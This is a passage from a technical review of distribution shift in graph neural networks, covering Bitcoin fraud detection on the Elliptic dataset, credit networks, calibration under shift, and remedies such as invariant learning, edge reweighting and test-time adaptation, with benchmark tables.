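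The same problem affects Maganti's most surprising claim, that random edges work better than real ones. GraphSAGE scored 0.290 with the real edges, 0.316 with no edges, and 0.380 when Maganti replaced the real edges with the same number of random ones. The paper describes the training as inductive, but the 0.290 is far below the inductive score of 0.689 and almost identical to the transductive score of 0.294. The precision and ROC-AUC also match those of the transductive network.

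Real edges helped in the comparisons that were clearly inductive. GraphSAGE beat an MLP by 14 points, although the two networks also differed in size. When Maganti trained the same architecture with and without edges, then trained a random forest on the resulting representations, the edges added 3.5 points. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that message passing adds a little on this graph, but not enough to match a forest that already has summaries of each transaction's neighbours.

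Maganti also chose when to stop training each network by checking its F1 on the test periods. This uses test labels, so the networks' scores are probably too high. This bias can't explain the forest's lead, because it favors only the networks.

One reason the edges add so little may be that the dataset cuts transactions' neighbourhoods short. As Šafář and colleagues point out, a three-hour snapshot leaves out most of the earlier transactions that supplied the money. The average transaction has only 2.3 neighbours in the dataset, and some transactions that spent bitcoins seem to have received none. An investigator with the full ledger could trace the money much further back.

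### Features that contain the future

Even the forest's score is probably too high. Šafář and colleagues worked out the meaning of more than 90% of Elliptic's features and found that most of the 94 supposedly local ones describe the Bitcoin addresses in the transaction. These features include the total an address ever received and the time between its first and last use. Elliptic calculated all of them at a single point in the ledger, after the test period ended.

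A transaction from 2016 can therefore contain information about 2017. If an address stopped operating when the market closed, the feature that records how long it was active reflects the closure, even for transactions from the year before. A bank that screens payments as they arrive would not have this feature.

An address has the same feature values in every transaction, and Elliptic derived each transaction's label from the addresses that sent the money. If an illicit address appears in both the training and test periods, a model can recognise the address without learning anything about the crime.

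Predicting labels for addresses instead of transactions avoids this repetition, because each address occurs only once. Liang and colleagues did this with Elliptic++, an extension of the dataset that has 265,354 labelled addresses. A random forest had an F1 of 0.846 on the usual test set, which is split without regard to time. When they trained on addresses that first appeared in periods 1 to 34 and tested on later ones, F1 fell to 0.257 and recall fell from 0.787 to 0.196. The illicit share was 5.4% in training and 5.3% in testing, so a change in the overall class proportions can't be the cause.

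Some of the drop may have occurred because the original test was too easy. One criminal group can control many addresses, and a split that ignores time can put some of them in training and others in testing, much as a random split does with close variants of a molecule. The 0.846 is therefore not a fair measure of how well the forest would have done if nothing had changed.

Liang and colleagues then recalculated the features of the training addresses using only transactions up to the end of the training period. The forest's F1 rose slightly, to 0.291, but scores varied too much between runs for the rise to mean much. The recalculation changed the features of only 1.45% of the training addresses, since most were active only briefly. Logistic regression scored 0.285, so the forest's large advantage had disappeared.

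### Fixed thresholds

Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, take a different view of the failure on Elliptic. They argue that the main problem is a fixed threshold for flagging transactions and not a decline in the model's ability to rank them. They measure the cost of errors as

L = C_FN × (missed illicit transactions) + C_FP × (false alarms),

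and assume that a missed crime costs 10 or 25 times as much as a false alarm. If the model's probabilities are right and the ratio is 25, it is worth investigating any transaction with at least a 1 in 26 chance (3.8%) of being illicit.

As in the example of the cough, label shift makes those probabilities wrong. Suppose a model trained on data in which 11.6% of transactions are illicit gives a transaction a 50% chance of being illicit. If the illicit share falls to 0.3% and nothing else changes, the correct probability is 2.2%, so the transaction is no longer worth investigating.

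For each test period, Bhatt and Sharma trained a logistic regression on the previous ten periods. They compared the cost of using the threshold chosen in training with the cost of using the best threshold for that test period, which nobody could know in advance. The training threshold often cost nearly twice as much or more.

But a large gap doesn't prove that the ranking was still good. Suppose a model flags 11% of transactions at random in a period with 957 licit and 3 illicit ones. On average, it produces about 105 false alarms and misses 2.7 illicit transactions, for a total cost of 172 at a cost ratio of 25. The best policy, flagging nothing, costs 75, so the fixed threshold more than doubles the cost even though the model can't rank transactions at all.

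Both problems probably occur in the Elliptic data. A better threshold would reduce false alarms when crime becomes rarer, but it can't help a model find illicit transactions that it ranks below licit ones. Bhatt and Sharma also state that every feature uses only information available at the time, but findings by Šafář and colleagues contradict this. Bhatt and Sharma's logistic regression may therefore have ranked transactions better than it could have in real use.

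*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) reports results that look more favourable to ranking. A random forest trained on periods 1 to 34 had a ROC-AUC of 0.85 and an average precision of 0.54 on periods 42 onwards. However, this test set includes period 42, when the market was still open and illicit transactions were common. The forest also used Elliptic's original features. Using only the study's graph features, which were calculated without using later data, gave an average precision of just 0.05.

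### Rising prices and unpaid loans

The price of a bitcoin rose from about $430 at the start of the Elliptic data in January 2016 to about $4,400 at the end in October 2017. A $500 ransom would have been 1.16 bitcoins at the start and 0.11 at the end. Elliptic's features record amounts in bitcoin, so any rule a model learned about those amounts, such as treating payments above 0.5 bitcoins as suspicious, could stop working even if people kept paying the same prices in dollars.

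Converting the amounts to dollars would remove this feature shift for ransoms and purchases. It could create a new one for people who choose amounts in bitcoin, such as an investor who moves exactly one bitcoin a month. Transaction fees are another complication because they depend on demand for space in the ledger as well as on the price. The format of transactions also changed with SegWit, an upgrade to the Bitcoin network. According to Šafář and colleagues, only the last four periods come after its activation.

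A boom can also lower the illicit share without any change in crime. Suppose a network has 10,000 illicit and 90,000 licit transactions a week, and new investors raise the licit number to 490,000. The illicit share drops from 10% to 2%. If the new investors behave like the old ones, this is nearly pure label shift, and recall should stay the same. A market closure can lower the share by the same amount while recall collapses, so a team can't tell from the share alone whether recall has fallen.

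Something similar happened over the longer run. Liang and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of Bitcoin users and half of transactions were involved in illegal activity between 2009 and 2017, and that the share fell as ordinary people adopted the currency. Elliptic covers less than two years, during which the price mostly rose, so it is too short to separate the effect of prices from that of the closure. *Bitcoin Research with a Transaction Graph Dataset* (2024) describes a graph of 670 million transactions over nearly 13 years, which include several booms and crashes. Researchers could use it to train a model on one boom and test it on the following crash and the next boom.

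Credit networks have a different weakness, because a recession can change what the label means. *DGraph* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a graph of about 3 million users of the Chinese lending company Finvolution, 1 million of whom have labels. An edge means that one user named another as an emergency contact, and users are labelled fraudsters if they leave a loan unpaid for a long time despite reminders. Huang and colleagues found that fraudsters generally differ from other users in their connections, their neighbours and the timing of their activity.

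In a recession, more honest borrowers fail to repay. As an invented example, suppose 1% of borrowers never intend to repay, another 1% lose their jobs and can't, and a model flags 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. It then finds 45% of the unpaid loans. If job losses raise the second group to 5% of borrowers, the model finds only 22%, although it still flags 80% of the dishonest borrowers. As with the dark market, the class now contains a different mix of people.

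What the edges indicate could change as well. People often name relatives or colleagues as their emergency contacts, so a factory closure may leave several connected borrowers unable to pay at the same time. An unpaid loan at a neighbouring node, which might have suggested a fraud ring in better times, would then suggest a local economic problem. A model trained before the recession couldn't distinguish the two from the edges alone.

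### How criminals adapt

Criminals can change some signs of illicit activity more easily than others. Weber and colleagues note that illicit transactions tend to have few inputs, because spending from many addresses at once reveals that the addresses belong to the same person. Exchanges combine many inputs to save on fees. A criminal who imitated an exchange by doing the same would give investigators a way to link the addresses. A detector that relies on the number of inputs may therefore stay useful longer than one that relies on round amounts or the time of day, which a criminal can easily vary.

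*The Shape of Money Laundering* (Bellei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Elliptic2, a graph of 49 million groups of Bitcoin addresses, each group thought to have one owner. The graph contains 121,810 small labelled subgraphs, of which 2,763 are labelled suspicious because money moves through them from a criminal source to a legitimate service such as an exchange. In the paper's test, a graph neural network called GLASS flagged 245 of the 291 suspicious subgraphs, along with 765 of the 11,890 licit ones.

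GLASS used only the connections, because the node and edge features were too large to fit in memory. Launderers could therefore try to evade it by changing only the route, for instance by sending the money through another address, though we don't know how well this would work. Bellei and colleagues divided the subgraphs at random and used data from a single year, so their result doesn't show whether laundering takes the same shapes from one year to the next.

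When launderers adapt, they can affect the labels too. Bellei and colleagues followed each payment for at most six steps. If launderers start using seven, the traced path stops before it reaches a labelled destination, and the dataset contains no suspicious examples of the new method. A model trained and tested on such data could keep a high score while missing that method completely.

*Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces through Bitcoin transaction networks* examined 40 million transactions linked to 31 dark markets between 2011 and 2021, and found that a small group of participants accounted for a large part of the trade. After a market closes, the patterns a model has learned may soon reappear if these participants move to another market and trade as before, but the largest source of those patterns disappears if they leave or change their methods.

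Gradual changes may give a team some time to react. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) added artificial changes in stages to networks of real transactions. One of their monitors typically gave a warning 27 steps before the changes began to harm the model's predictions, but none warned of the real market closure.

### Labels that arrive late

The retrained forest of Weber and colleagues had the true labels of each period before the next one began. No real team would have this advantage, because investigations take longer. With periods of 13.4 days, a delay of three months is about seven periods. A team making predictions for period 49 would then have labels only up to period 42, and none from after the closure.

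Late labels can also be mistaken for label shift. Suppose 11% of transactions are illicit in every period, but investigators identify only 30% of them in the first month. If the team treats the rest as licit, the illicit share in the newest data appears to be 3.3%. A model retrained on these data would be trained to classify the other 7.7% of transactions as licit, although they are crimes and many may be of the newest type. Leaving recent transactions unlabelled until investigators have had time to examine them avoids this error, but it makes the training data older.

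Unfinished investigations are unlikely to have caused the fall in Elliptic's illicit share, because the company released its labels almost two years after the last transaction. They would also have lowered the share most in the latest periods, but it had recovered by period 49.

Detectors that need no labels, one possible answer to these changes, have done badly on Bitcoin data. Lorenz, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain*, found that methods which only look for unusual transactions were inadequate. This makes sense if criminals try to look ordinary and many unusual transactions are legal. Active learning, where the model selects which transactions experts should label next, worked better. With 5% of the labels, it matched a model trained on all of them.

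Active learning could shorten the delay after a closure if experts can judge a new transaction within days. But it tends to select transactions for which the model's predictions are uncertain, and after period 43 the model may have misclassified the new crimes with high confidence. Checking some transactions at random would guard against that, but it would be slow because, at an illicit share of 0.3%, investigators would have to examine more than 300 transactions on average to find one crime.

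## Recognising a shift without labels and matching the remedy to it

A team that applies a trained graph neural network to new graphs usually has no labels for them at first, but it can compare their features, sizes and connections with those of the training graphs. Some shifts are obvious from this comparison, but others can't be detected this way. The remedies are also limited, because each corrects for one kind of change and relies on something else staying fixed.

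### Visible and invisible changes

Counting nodes and neighbours is enough to find a change in size or degree. Comparing the averages and spreads of the features reveals many feature shifts, but not all. In the four-node path example from the section on feature shift, the two graphs had the same overall features but different representations after one layer, so comparing the representations as well would catch that case.

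Even some concept shifts can be detected without labels. In the two-class graph from the same section, the feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with independent noise. A team can multiply the features at the two ends of every edge and average the results. The average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if 80% of edges join nodes of the same class, and −0.6 if only 20% do. The change of sign reveals the reversal of homophily that made nearly every vote among neighbours wrong. This works only because the features still indicate the same classes as before.

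When a bank extends its definition of fraud, the accounts and payments stay the same. The adjacency matrix A and feature matrix X are therefore unchanged, as is every quantity calculated from them, so no amount of unlabelled data can reveal the new definition.

A detectable change can also be harmless. If two graphs each have a million independent nodes, a standard test will detect a difference of 0.01 standard deviations in a feature's average, but a difference that small would change hardly any predictions.

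*When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) relates differences between graphs to changes in a fixed network's representations. It splits these changes into sampling terms, which arise because each graph is a finite sample from its domain, and a term for the real difference between the domains. This suggests that training on larger graphs helps with the sampling terms but not with the domain difference. The analysis covers representations, not labels, so it can't address a case like the bank's new definition.

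### Estimating class proportions and accuracy

Counting a model's predictions gives a biased estimate of the class proportions, but a team can correct the bias if it knows the model's error rates. Suppose a detector flags 80% of fraudulent accounts and 10% of honest ones in held-out training data. If it flags 17% of the accounts in a new graph, the share of fraud p satisfies

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.17,

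so p is 10%. This method, adjusted classify and count, assumes pure label shift, because the error rates within each class must stay the same.

Damke and Hüllermeier (2025) show in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* that graphs often violate this assumption. If the new accounts are in another part of the network where the detector catches only 50% of fraud, it flags 14% of accounts, and the formula estimates the share of fraud at 6% instead of 10%. They propose estimating the error rates mainly from labelled nodes that are structurally close to the test nodes. A second correction accounts for neighbours in graphs where many edges join nodes of different classes. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* applies the first correction to a newer estimator, which compares whole distributions of predictions instead of counts, and reports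 better estimates than standard methods under structural shift. Both approaches need some labelled nodes that resemble the test nodes.

Other methods estimate accuracy directly. *GNNEvaluator* (2023) trains a second model to predict a network's accuracy on an unlabelled graph, assuming covariate shift and an unchanged set of classes. *Online GNN Evaluation Under Test-time Graph Distribution Shifts* (2024) retrains the network on the test graph, using the network's own predictions as labels, and measures how much its behaviour changes. The resulting score correlated strongly with the true error on several shifted graphs.

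No method that estimates accuracy without labels can work for every shift. If a network is 90% accurate on a two-class task and the labels swap, its accuracy falls to 10%, but a label-free estimate stays the same because the data it uses hasn't changed.

### When shift breaks calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, July 2026) derives a formula for how a shift affects calibration in a network that averages over neighbours and then applies a linear classifier to two equally common classes.

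If t is the size of the classifier's score for a node, the stated confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and the true accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−κt)). The model is overconfident if κ is below 1 and underconfident if κ is above 1. For a network calibrated on a graph with homophily h and applied to one with homophily h′,

κ = (2h′ − 1)(1 + 4h(1 − h)ρ) / [(2h − 1)(1 + 4h′(1 − h′)ρ)],

where ρ measures how clearly the features separate the classes. The two-class example has ρ = 1. The table applies the theory to it, starting from a homophily of 0.8 and ten neighbours per node.

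| Change in the test graph | κ | Accuracy of predictions stated at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 90% |
| Homophily rises to 0.9 | 1.61 | 97% |
| Homophily falls to 0.6 | 0.28 | 65% |
| Homophily falls to 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Homophily falls to 0.2 | −1 | 10% |
| Variance of the feature noise doubles | 0.62 | 80% |
| Neighbours per node fall to 5 | 0.5 | 75% |

Noisier features change the probability of a label given those features, so the increase in noise that Bahi calls covariate shift doesn't fit the usual definition of the term.

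The last row corrects Bahi's description of κ as independent of the number of neighbours. That number cancels out of the formula only if it is the same in both graphs. Otherwise the derivation multiplies κ by the ratio of the two numbers, here 5/10. A degree shift can therefore make a model overconfident even if homophily and noise don't change.

Temperature scaling, the usual remedy, divides every score by one number T. The predicted best value of T is 1/κ, or about 3.6 when homophily falls to 0.6. In simulations, this value differed from the actual best temperature by 0.11 on average. Scaling changes the stated confidence but not the predicted classes, so it can't repair the case with κ = −1, where the predictions are reversed.

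Finding T requires an estimate of the accuracy on the new graph. Bahi's label-free method, STAC, makes two estimates, one from the share of confident predictions and one from how often predictions agree when the inputs change slightly. It then sets T so that the average confidence equals the lower estimate. The next table gives the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points) on five real graphs with added feature noise.

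| Graph | Homophily | No correction | STAC | T from training graph | T from test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| questions | 0.84 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| minesweeper | 0.68 | 12.3 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| tolokers | 0.59 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 8.5 | 43.2 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| roman-empire | 0.05 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 2.2 |

STAC roughly halved the error on simulated graphs, but on all five real ones it did worse than no correction. On amazon-ratings it estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true figure was 38%. A single temperature fitted with test labels worked on every graph, so the theory's form seems right and the problem is estimating the accuracy without labels.

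A small number of labels would supply the missing information. By Hoeffding's inequality, the accuracy on 200 randomly chosen test nodes is within about 10 points of the accuracy on the whole graph, with probability 95%. This estimate is rough, but STAC was off by 43 points. The sample would also reveal a change in what the labels mean.

### Invariant learning

The remedies for lost accuracy fall into four families, which differ in the information they use and in what they assume.

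| Remedy | Information used besides labelled training graphs | What has to stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant learning | Usually several known training environments | The relation between some part of the graph and the label |
| Alignment of representations | Unlabelled test graphs, or several environments | Class proportions, and the label that goes with each representation |
| Reweighting of edges | An unlabelled test graph | The features of each class |
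| Correction for class proportions | Unlabelled test graphs | The features and neighbourhoods of each class |

Invariant learning aims to base predictions on features that are equally reliable in every training environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a representation if the best final classifier for it differs between environments. VREx penalises the variance of the loss across environments. If a scaffold correctly indicates activity for 95% of one laboratory's molecules and 60% of another's, a model that relies on it will have very different losses on the two sets, so the VREx penalty will discourage that reliance.

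The penalty has little effect if the environments are too similar. In GOOD-Motif's concept split by base, a model that uses only the base would be wrong about 1% to 5% of the time, depending on the environment. If the three error rates were 1%, 3% and 5%, their variance would be less than 0.0003. Gui and colleagues found that VREx scored 81.56% on this split and ordinary training (ERM) scored 81.44%.

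Two graph methods search for the part of a graph that determines its label. DIR selects a part of each graph as the presumed cause and combines its representation with those of the remaining parts of other graphs, which weakens chance pairings. CIGA looks for a subgraph shared by graphs of the same class, and doesn't need to know which environment each graph came from.

Message passing creates a further difficulty for node-level tasks. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) considers a model in which one group of features causes the label and another is merely associated with it. IRM and VREx can find the causal features if the nodes are unconnected. The paper proves that when the nodes are connected, minimising the IRM or VREx penalty can produce a network that relies on the associated features instead. The network has to learn which features are causal and how they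 spread along edges, and a penalty on the losses alone may not be enough for both.

### Alignment and its blind spots

Alignment makes the representations of two groups of graphs indistinguishable, so that a classifier trained on one group should work on the other. DANN trains a second network to predict which group a representation came from, and trains the main network to predict the labels while maximising the second network's error.

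Giving node representations the same distribution in the training and test graphs causes errors under label shift. Suppose half of the training nodes belong to class 1 but only 20% of the test nodes do. If the distributions of representations match, a classifier that is perfect on the training graph will assign half of the test nodes to class 1, so it will misclassify at least 30% of all test nodes.

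Alignment also fails if the same neighbourhood goes with different labels in the two graphs, which is the case considered in the error bound for conditional structure shift (CSS). The representations may already match, in which case making them more alike can't help. On the MAG citation networks from six countries, Liu and colleagues found that DANN averaged 21.9% accuracy over ten pairs of countries, compared with 22.1% for ordinary training.

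### Reweighting edges and classes

Edge reweighting changes how much each neighbour contributes, so that neighbourhoods in the training graph resemble those in the test graph. Liu and colleagues introduced the first such method, StruRW, in 2023. It uses the network's own predictions as labels to estimate how often nodes from each pair of classes are linked in the test graph, and compares this with the training graph. Their 2024 method, Pair-Align, corrects for errors in those predictions and for label shift.

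Suppose 80% of a training node's neighbours share its class, but only 60% of a test node's do. Pair-Align gives neighbours in the same class a weight of 60/80 = 0.75 and other neighbours a weight of 40/20 = 2. A training node with eight neighbours of its own class and two of the other then has weighted totals of 6 and 4, which matches the 60:40 split in the test graph.

The test labels are unknown, so Pair-Align alternates between training the network and estimating the weights:

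1. Set every edge weight and class weight to 1.
2. Train the network on the training graph for several passes. Multiply each neighbour's contribution by its edge weight, and each node's loss by the weight of its class.
3. Run the network on both graphs. For edges in the training graph, tabulate the predicted pair of classes against the true pair. For edges in the test graph, tabulate only the predicted pairs.
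4. Find the mix of true pairs in the test graph that would best explain the predicted ones. In symbols, solve Σw = ν by least squares. Σ is the table from the training edges, ν contains the shares of predicted pairs in the test graph, and w is the ratio of each pair's share in the test graph to its share in training.
5. Convert w into edge weights by dividing by α. For each class, α is the ratio of the share of edge ends that belong to it in the test graph to the same share in training.
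6. Estimate the class weights in the same way from single nodes. Solve Cβ = μ, where C tabulates predicted against true classes in the training graph, μ contains the predicted class shares in the test graph, and β contains the class weights.
7. Return to step 2 with the new weights, and repeat until training ends.

The fourth step matters because prediction errors hide the true pattern. Suppose there are two equally common classes and the network is right about 80% of nodes, with independent errors. It then gives both ends of an edge within a class the same label 68% of the time, when it is right about both or wrong about both. It gives both ends of an edge between classes the same label 32% of the time. If 60% of test edges are within classes, only 54% appear to be within classes according to the predictions. StruRW would use the 54%, while Pair-Align recovers the 60%.

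The division in step 5 removes the effect of a class becoming more common. If a subject's share of all citation ends doubles but its papers still cite the same mix of subjects, w is 2 for its edges, α is also 2, and the edge weight stays at 1. StruRW omits this division.

Weights for rare pairs of classes are unreliable. If only 0.1% of edges join two classes, a few chance citations can double the estimate. Liu and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the shares in both graphs and penalise estimates of w and β that are far from 1. The method assumes that features within each class are the same in both graphs, and that edges are independent once the labels are known. It ignores changes in the number of neighbours, which have little effect on a network that averages over neighbours.

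The table shows the accuracy on MAG for four pairs of countries and the average over all ten pairs.

| Method | US to China | US to Russia | China to US | China to Russia | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.9% | 21.7% | 31.5% | 10.9% | 22.1% |
| DANN | 24.2% | 21.8% | 30.2% | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| StruRW | 31.6% | 29.0% | 37.1% | 17.9% | 27.1% |
| Pair-Align, class weights only | 27.0% | 21.4% | 31.2% | 11.4% | 22.7% |
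| Pair-Align, edge weights only | 37.9% | 35.1% | 43.3% | 32.1% | 34.9% |
| Pair-Align, both | 40.1% | 37.1% | 45.2% | 33.3% | 35.6% |

Edge weights raised average accuracy by almost 13 points, while class weights raised it by less than one point. The full method still misclassified nearly two thirds of the papers, even though Liu and colleagues used some test labels to choose the final networks.

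Correcting only for class proportions is the right remedy if nothing else has changed, as in the example of a cough during an epidemic. On MAG, the neighbourhoods had changed too, and the class weights didn't correct for that. Class weights wouldn't have fixed the detectors that failed on Elliptic either, where recall fell along with the share of illicit transactions.

### Adapting a network after training

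Pair-Align needs the labelled training graph, which a bank may be unable to share with whoever runs the model. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation*, leave the trained network fixed and reweight the edges of the test graph. Their method, TSA, stores only each class's mix of neighbours from the training graph. It weights edges using the inverse of Pair-Align's ratio so that test neighbourhoods resemble those the network learned from.

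TSA applies these weights only where the network is confident about the classes of both nodes on an edge, because a wrong class would give a wrong weight. It then learns how strongly each layer should rely on a node's neighbours relative to the node itself, depending on how many neighbours the node has. Finally, it adjusts the boundaries between classes with an existing method that doesn't use the graph, such as T3A, which builds a typical representation of each class from confidently classified test nodes and assigns every node to the class with the nearest representation.

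On MAG, most of the gain came from the last part, T3A. Averaged over the ten pairs, ordinary training scored 28.5%, T3A alone 42.8%, and TSA with T3A 43.9%. T3A therefore recovered 14 points without changing the edges, which complicates the conclusion from Pair-Align that the links are the main problem. However, a change in neighbourhoods moves the representations of a whole class, and T3A may compensate by moving the class's typical representation with them.

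The same adjustment, T3A, lowered accuracy in all six comparisons when Hsu and colleagues trained on older computer science papers and tested on newer ones. TENT adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident, which helps only if most of them were already right. In particle physics, it cut the F1 score from 57.5% to 0.04% when the network was trained on data with 140 other collisions and tested on data with 30.

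Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that TSA depends on good initial predictions and adds little when features change much more than structure. When they changed the physical process that produced the particles, which mainly shifts features, adding TSA to T3A raised F1 by only 0.3 points in each direction of transfer.

### The same methods under different shifts

The ranking of remedies depends on the kind of shift. The next table shows ROC-AUC on GOOD's HIV molecules under Gui and colleagues' split by size. It also includes results from GOOD's *Leaderboard*, a later comparison with a wider search for good training settings.

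| Method | Covariate, 2022 | Covariate, later | Concept, 2022 | Concept, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.94% | 59.19% | 63.26% | 61.91% |
| VREx | 58.53% | 58.49% | 60.23% | 61.21% |
| DANN | 58.68% | 62.38% | 65.27% | 65.15% |
| DIR | 57.11% | 57.67% | 72.61% | 74.39% |
| CIGA (second version) | – | 59.55% | – | 73.62% |

DIR scored 9 points higher than ordinary training when the link between size and label changed, but almost 3 points lower when the sizes were new. Gui and colleagues explain that DIR makes new combinations of existing parts, which weakens misleading links but creates no molecules of unfamiliar size. DIR also scored about 9 points below ordinary training on in-distribution data in the concept split, as we would expect if it had stopped using a clue that worked only on the training data.

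DIR is not a general remedy for concept shift. In 2022 it beat ordinary training on only three of the ten concept splits with graph-level tasks, and on none of the ten covariate splits. On the coloured digits it scored 22.69% under concept shift, against 42.87% for ordinary training. DIR selects part of a graph, but the misleading colour is present at every node, so no choice of nodes can exclude it.

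Most gains remained small after the wider search. On HIV molecules with new scaffolds, the best method scored 70.69% and ordinary training 69.55%, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points between individual runs. On PCBA's two covariate splits, no method gained more than 0.1 points. GSAT, which learns which edges a prediction needs and adds noise to the others, made larger gains on some splits. It reduced the error on ZINC molecules with new scaffolds by 21% and raised accuracy on new digit colours from 27.82% to 35.62%. But on HIV's splits by size, it scored 1.5 points above ordinary training under covariate shift and 5 points below it under concept shift.

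Newer methods have larger reported gains on some splits. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025) includes the method IGM, which scored 74.69% on artificial graphs with a new base, compared with 60.93% for ordinary training. On HIV molecules of new sizes, IGM gained 3.4 points. *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) introduces E2A, which fine-tunes a network on altered training examples and needs no environment labels. It scored best on 12 of 13 datasets. Its gains over ordinary training reached 24.5% on artificial graphs of new sizes and 12.74% on molecules from new assays.

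Those two figures are the largest gains, not typical ones, and the baseline varies between studies. On artificial graphs of new sizes, ordinary training scored 51.74% in 2022, 53.46% on the later leaderboard and 46.63% in the 2025 comparison. A method that beats one of these scores by a few points might not beat another.

### Self-supervised and pretrained networks

Self-supervised training teaches a network about the graph without labels, which might keep it from relying on clues that predict the label only in the training data. Hao and colleagues tested this idea with methods including DGI, which trains a network to tell the nodes of a real graph from those of a scrambled copy. After this training, only a simple classifier learns from labels.

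On computer science papers from 2014–2016, DGI alone scored 38.6%, compared with 42.6% for ordinary training of the same type of network, GraphSAGE. Hao and colleagues' Co-Train, which combines the two kinds of training, reached 49.8%. It learns both representations together and adjusts how much of the self-supervised one to add.

That gain depends partly on the network. With GAT, Co-Train scored 50.6% on the same papers, but EERM, an older invariant method, reached 49.2%. On papers from 2018–2020, EERM was slightly ahead. On Twitch, Co-Train with DGI raised the average ROC-AUC by about 9 points with a GCN and 3 with GCNII, so it helped the weaker network more. In the last test period of Elliptic, every method scored between 47% and 51%.

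Pretrained networks meant for reuse across many kinds of graph face wider shifts. In *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) distinguish a graph's topic from its format, since two graphs can describe the same things in different ways. They test the two separately because success with a new topic doesn't imply that a network can handle a new format. In their May 2026 safety study, Guo and colleagues compared networks under changes of degree, time and scaffold, and on knowledge graphs with entities absent from training. They concluded that reliability depends on the application and the shift.

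Controlled experiments give similar results. *GraphUniverse* (2025) generates families of graphs that differ in chosen properties. The sum-based GIN was very sensitive to changes in degree when nodes had few neighbours. GraphSAGE lost accuracy when homophily rose from a low level, which the paper calls counterintuitive. This loss is less surprising given Loveland and colleagues' formula, in which a network trained on heterophilous nodes has a smaller margin on more homophilous ones.

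### Untestable causal assumptions

Invariant methods assume that some part of the graph has the same relation to the label in every environment. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) shows why training data may not reveal which part that is. In its example, each graph has a causal piece and a spurious piece. The causal piece is mismatched with the label in 20% of graphs in each of two environments, while the spurious piece is mismatched in 10% of graphs in one environment and 30% in the other.

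Suppose the environments are equally large. If we know which environment each graph came from, the piece that disagrees with the label at a constant rate is easy to identify. If the data are mixed without recording the environments, both pieces disagree with the label in 20% of graphs. Swapping the roles of the two pieces would then produce exactly the same training data, so any algorithm must choose the same piece in both cases and will be wrong in one of them.

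Some methods are designed to infer the environments. In the paper's experiments, two of them, MoleOOD and GIL, inferred the environments incorrectly and performed worse than ordinary training. The paper also argues that, without further assumptions, users can't verify that the conditions these methods need are met.

The paper also proposes a weaker requirement than knowing the environments. The causal piece can be learned if the same piece, whether causal or spurious, is more closely tied to the label in every training environment. The example violates this condition because the spurious piece is the better clue in one environment and the worse one in the other. The condition is still an assumption about how the data arose.

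Defenders of invariant learning can answer that every method needs such an assumption, including ordinary training, which assumes that nothing changes. *CGRL* argues that predictions based on a stable mechanism should stay accurate when other things correlated with the label change. It concedes that node-level data often lack known environments, and that forcing a representation to be the same in every environment can remove useful information about a node's surroundings. The case for invariant learning is strongest where knowledge from outside the data supports the assumption, as chemistry does for some molecular properties. It is weaker for friendships or payments, where people can change the mechanism itself.

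Gui and colleagues likewise write that "models cannot be expected to solve unknown distribution shifts", and recommend giving a model information about the expected shift through its training environments. Their results show how much labelled examples from another environment can help. On HIV's concept split by size, ordinary training scored 44.75% when they chose the final network using familiar data, and 63.26% when they used labelled molecules with a different link between size and label. They used these labels only to choose between versions of one network, and the gain of 18.5 points is about twice what DIR added.
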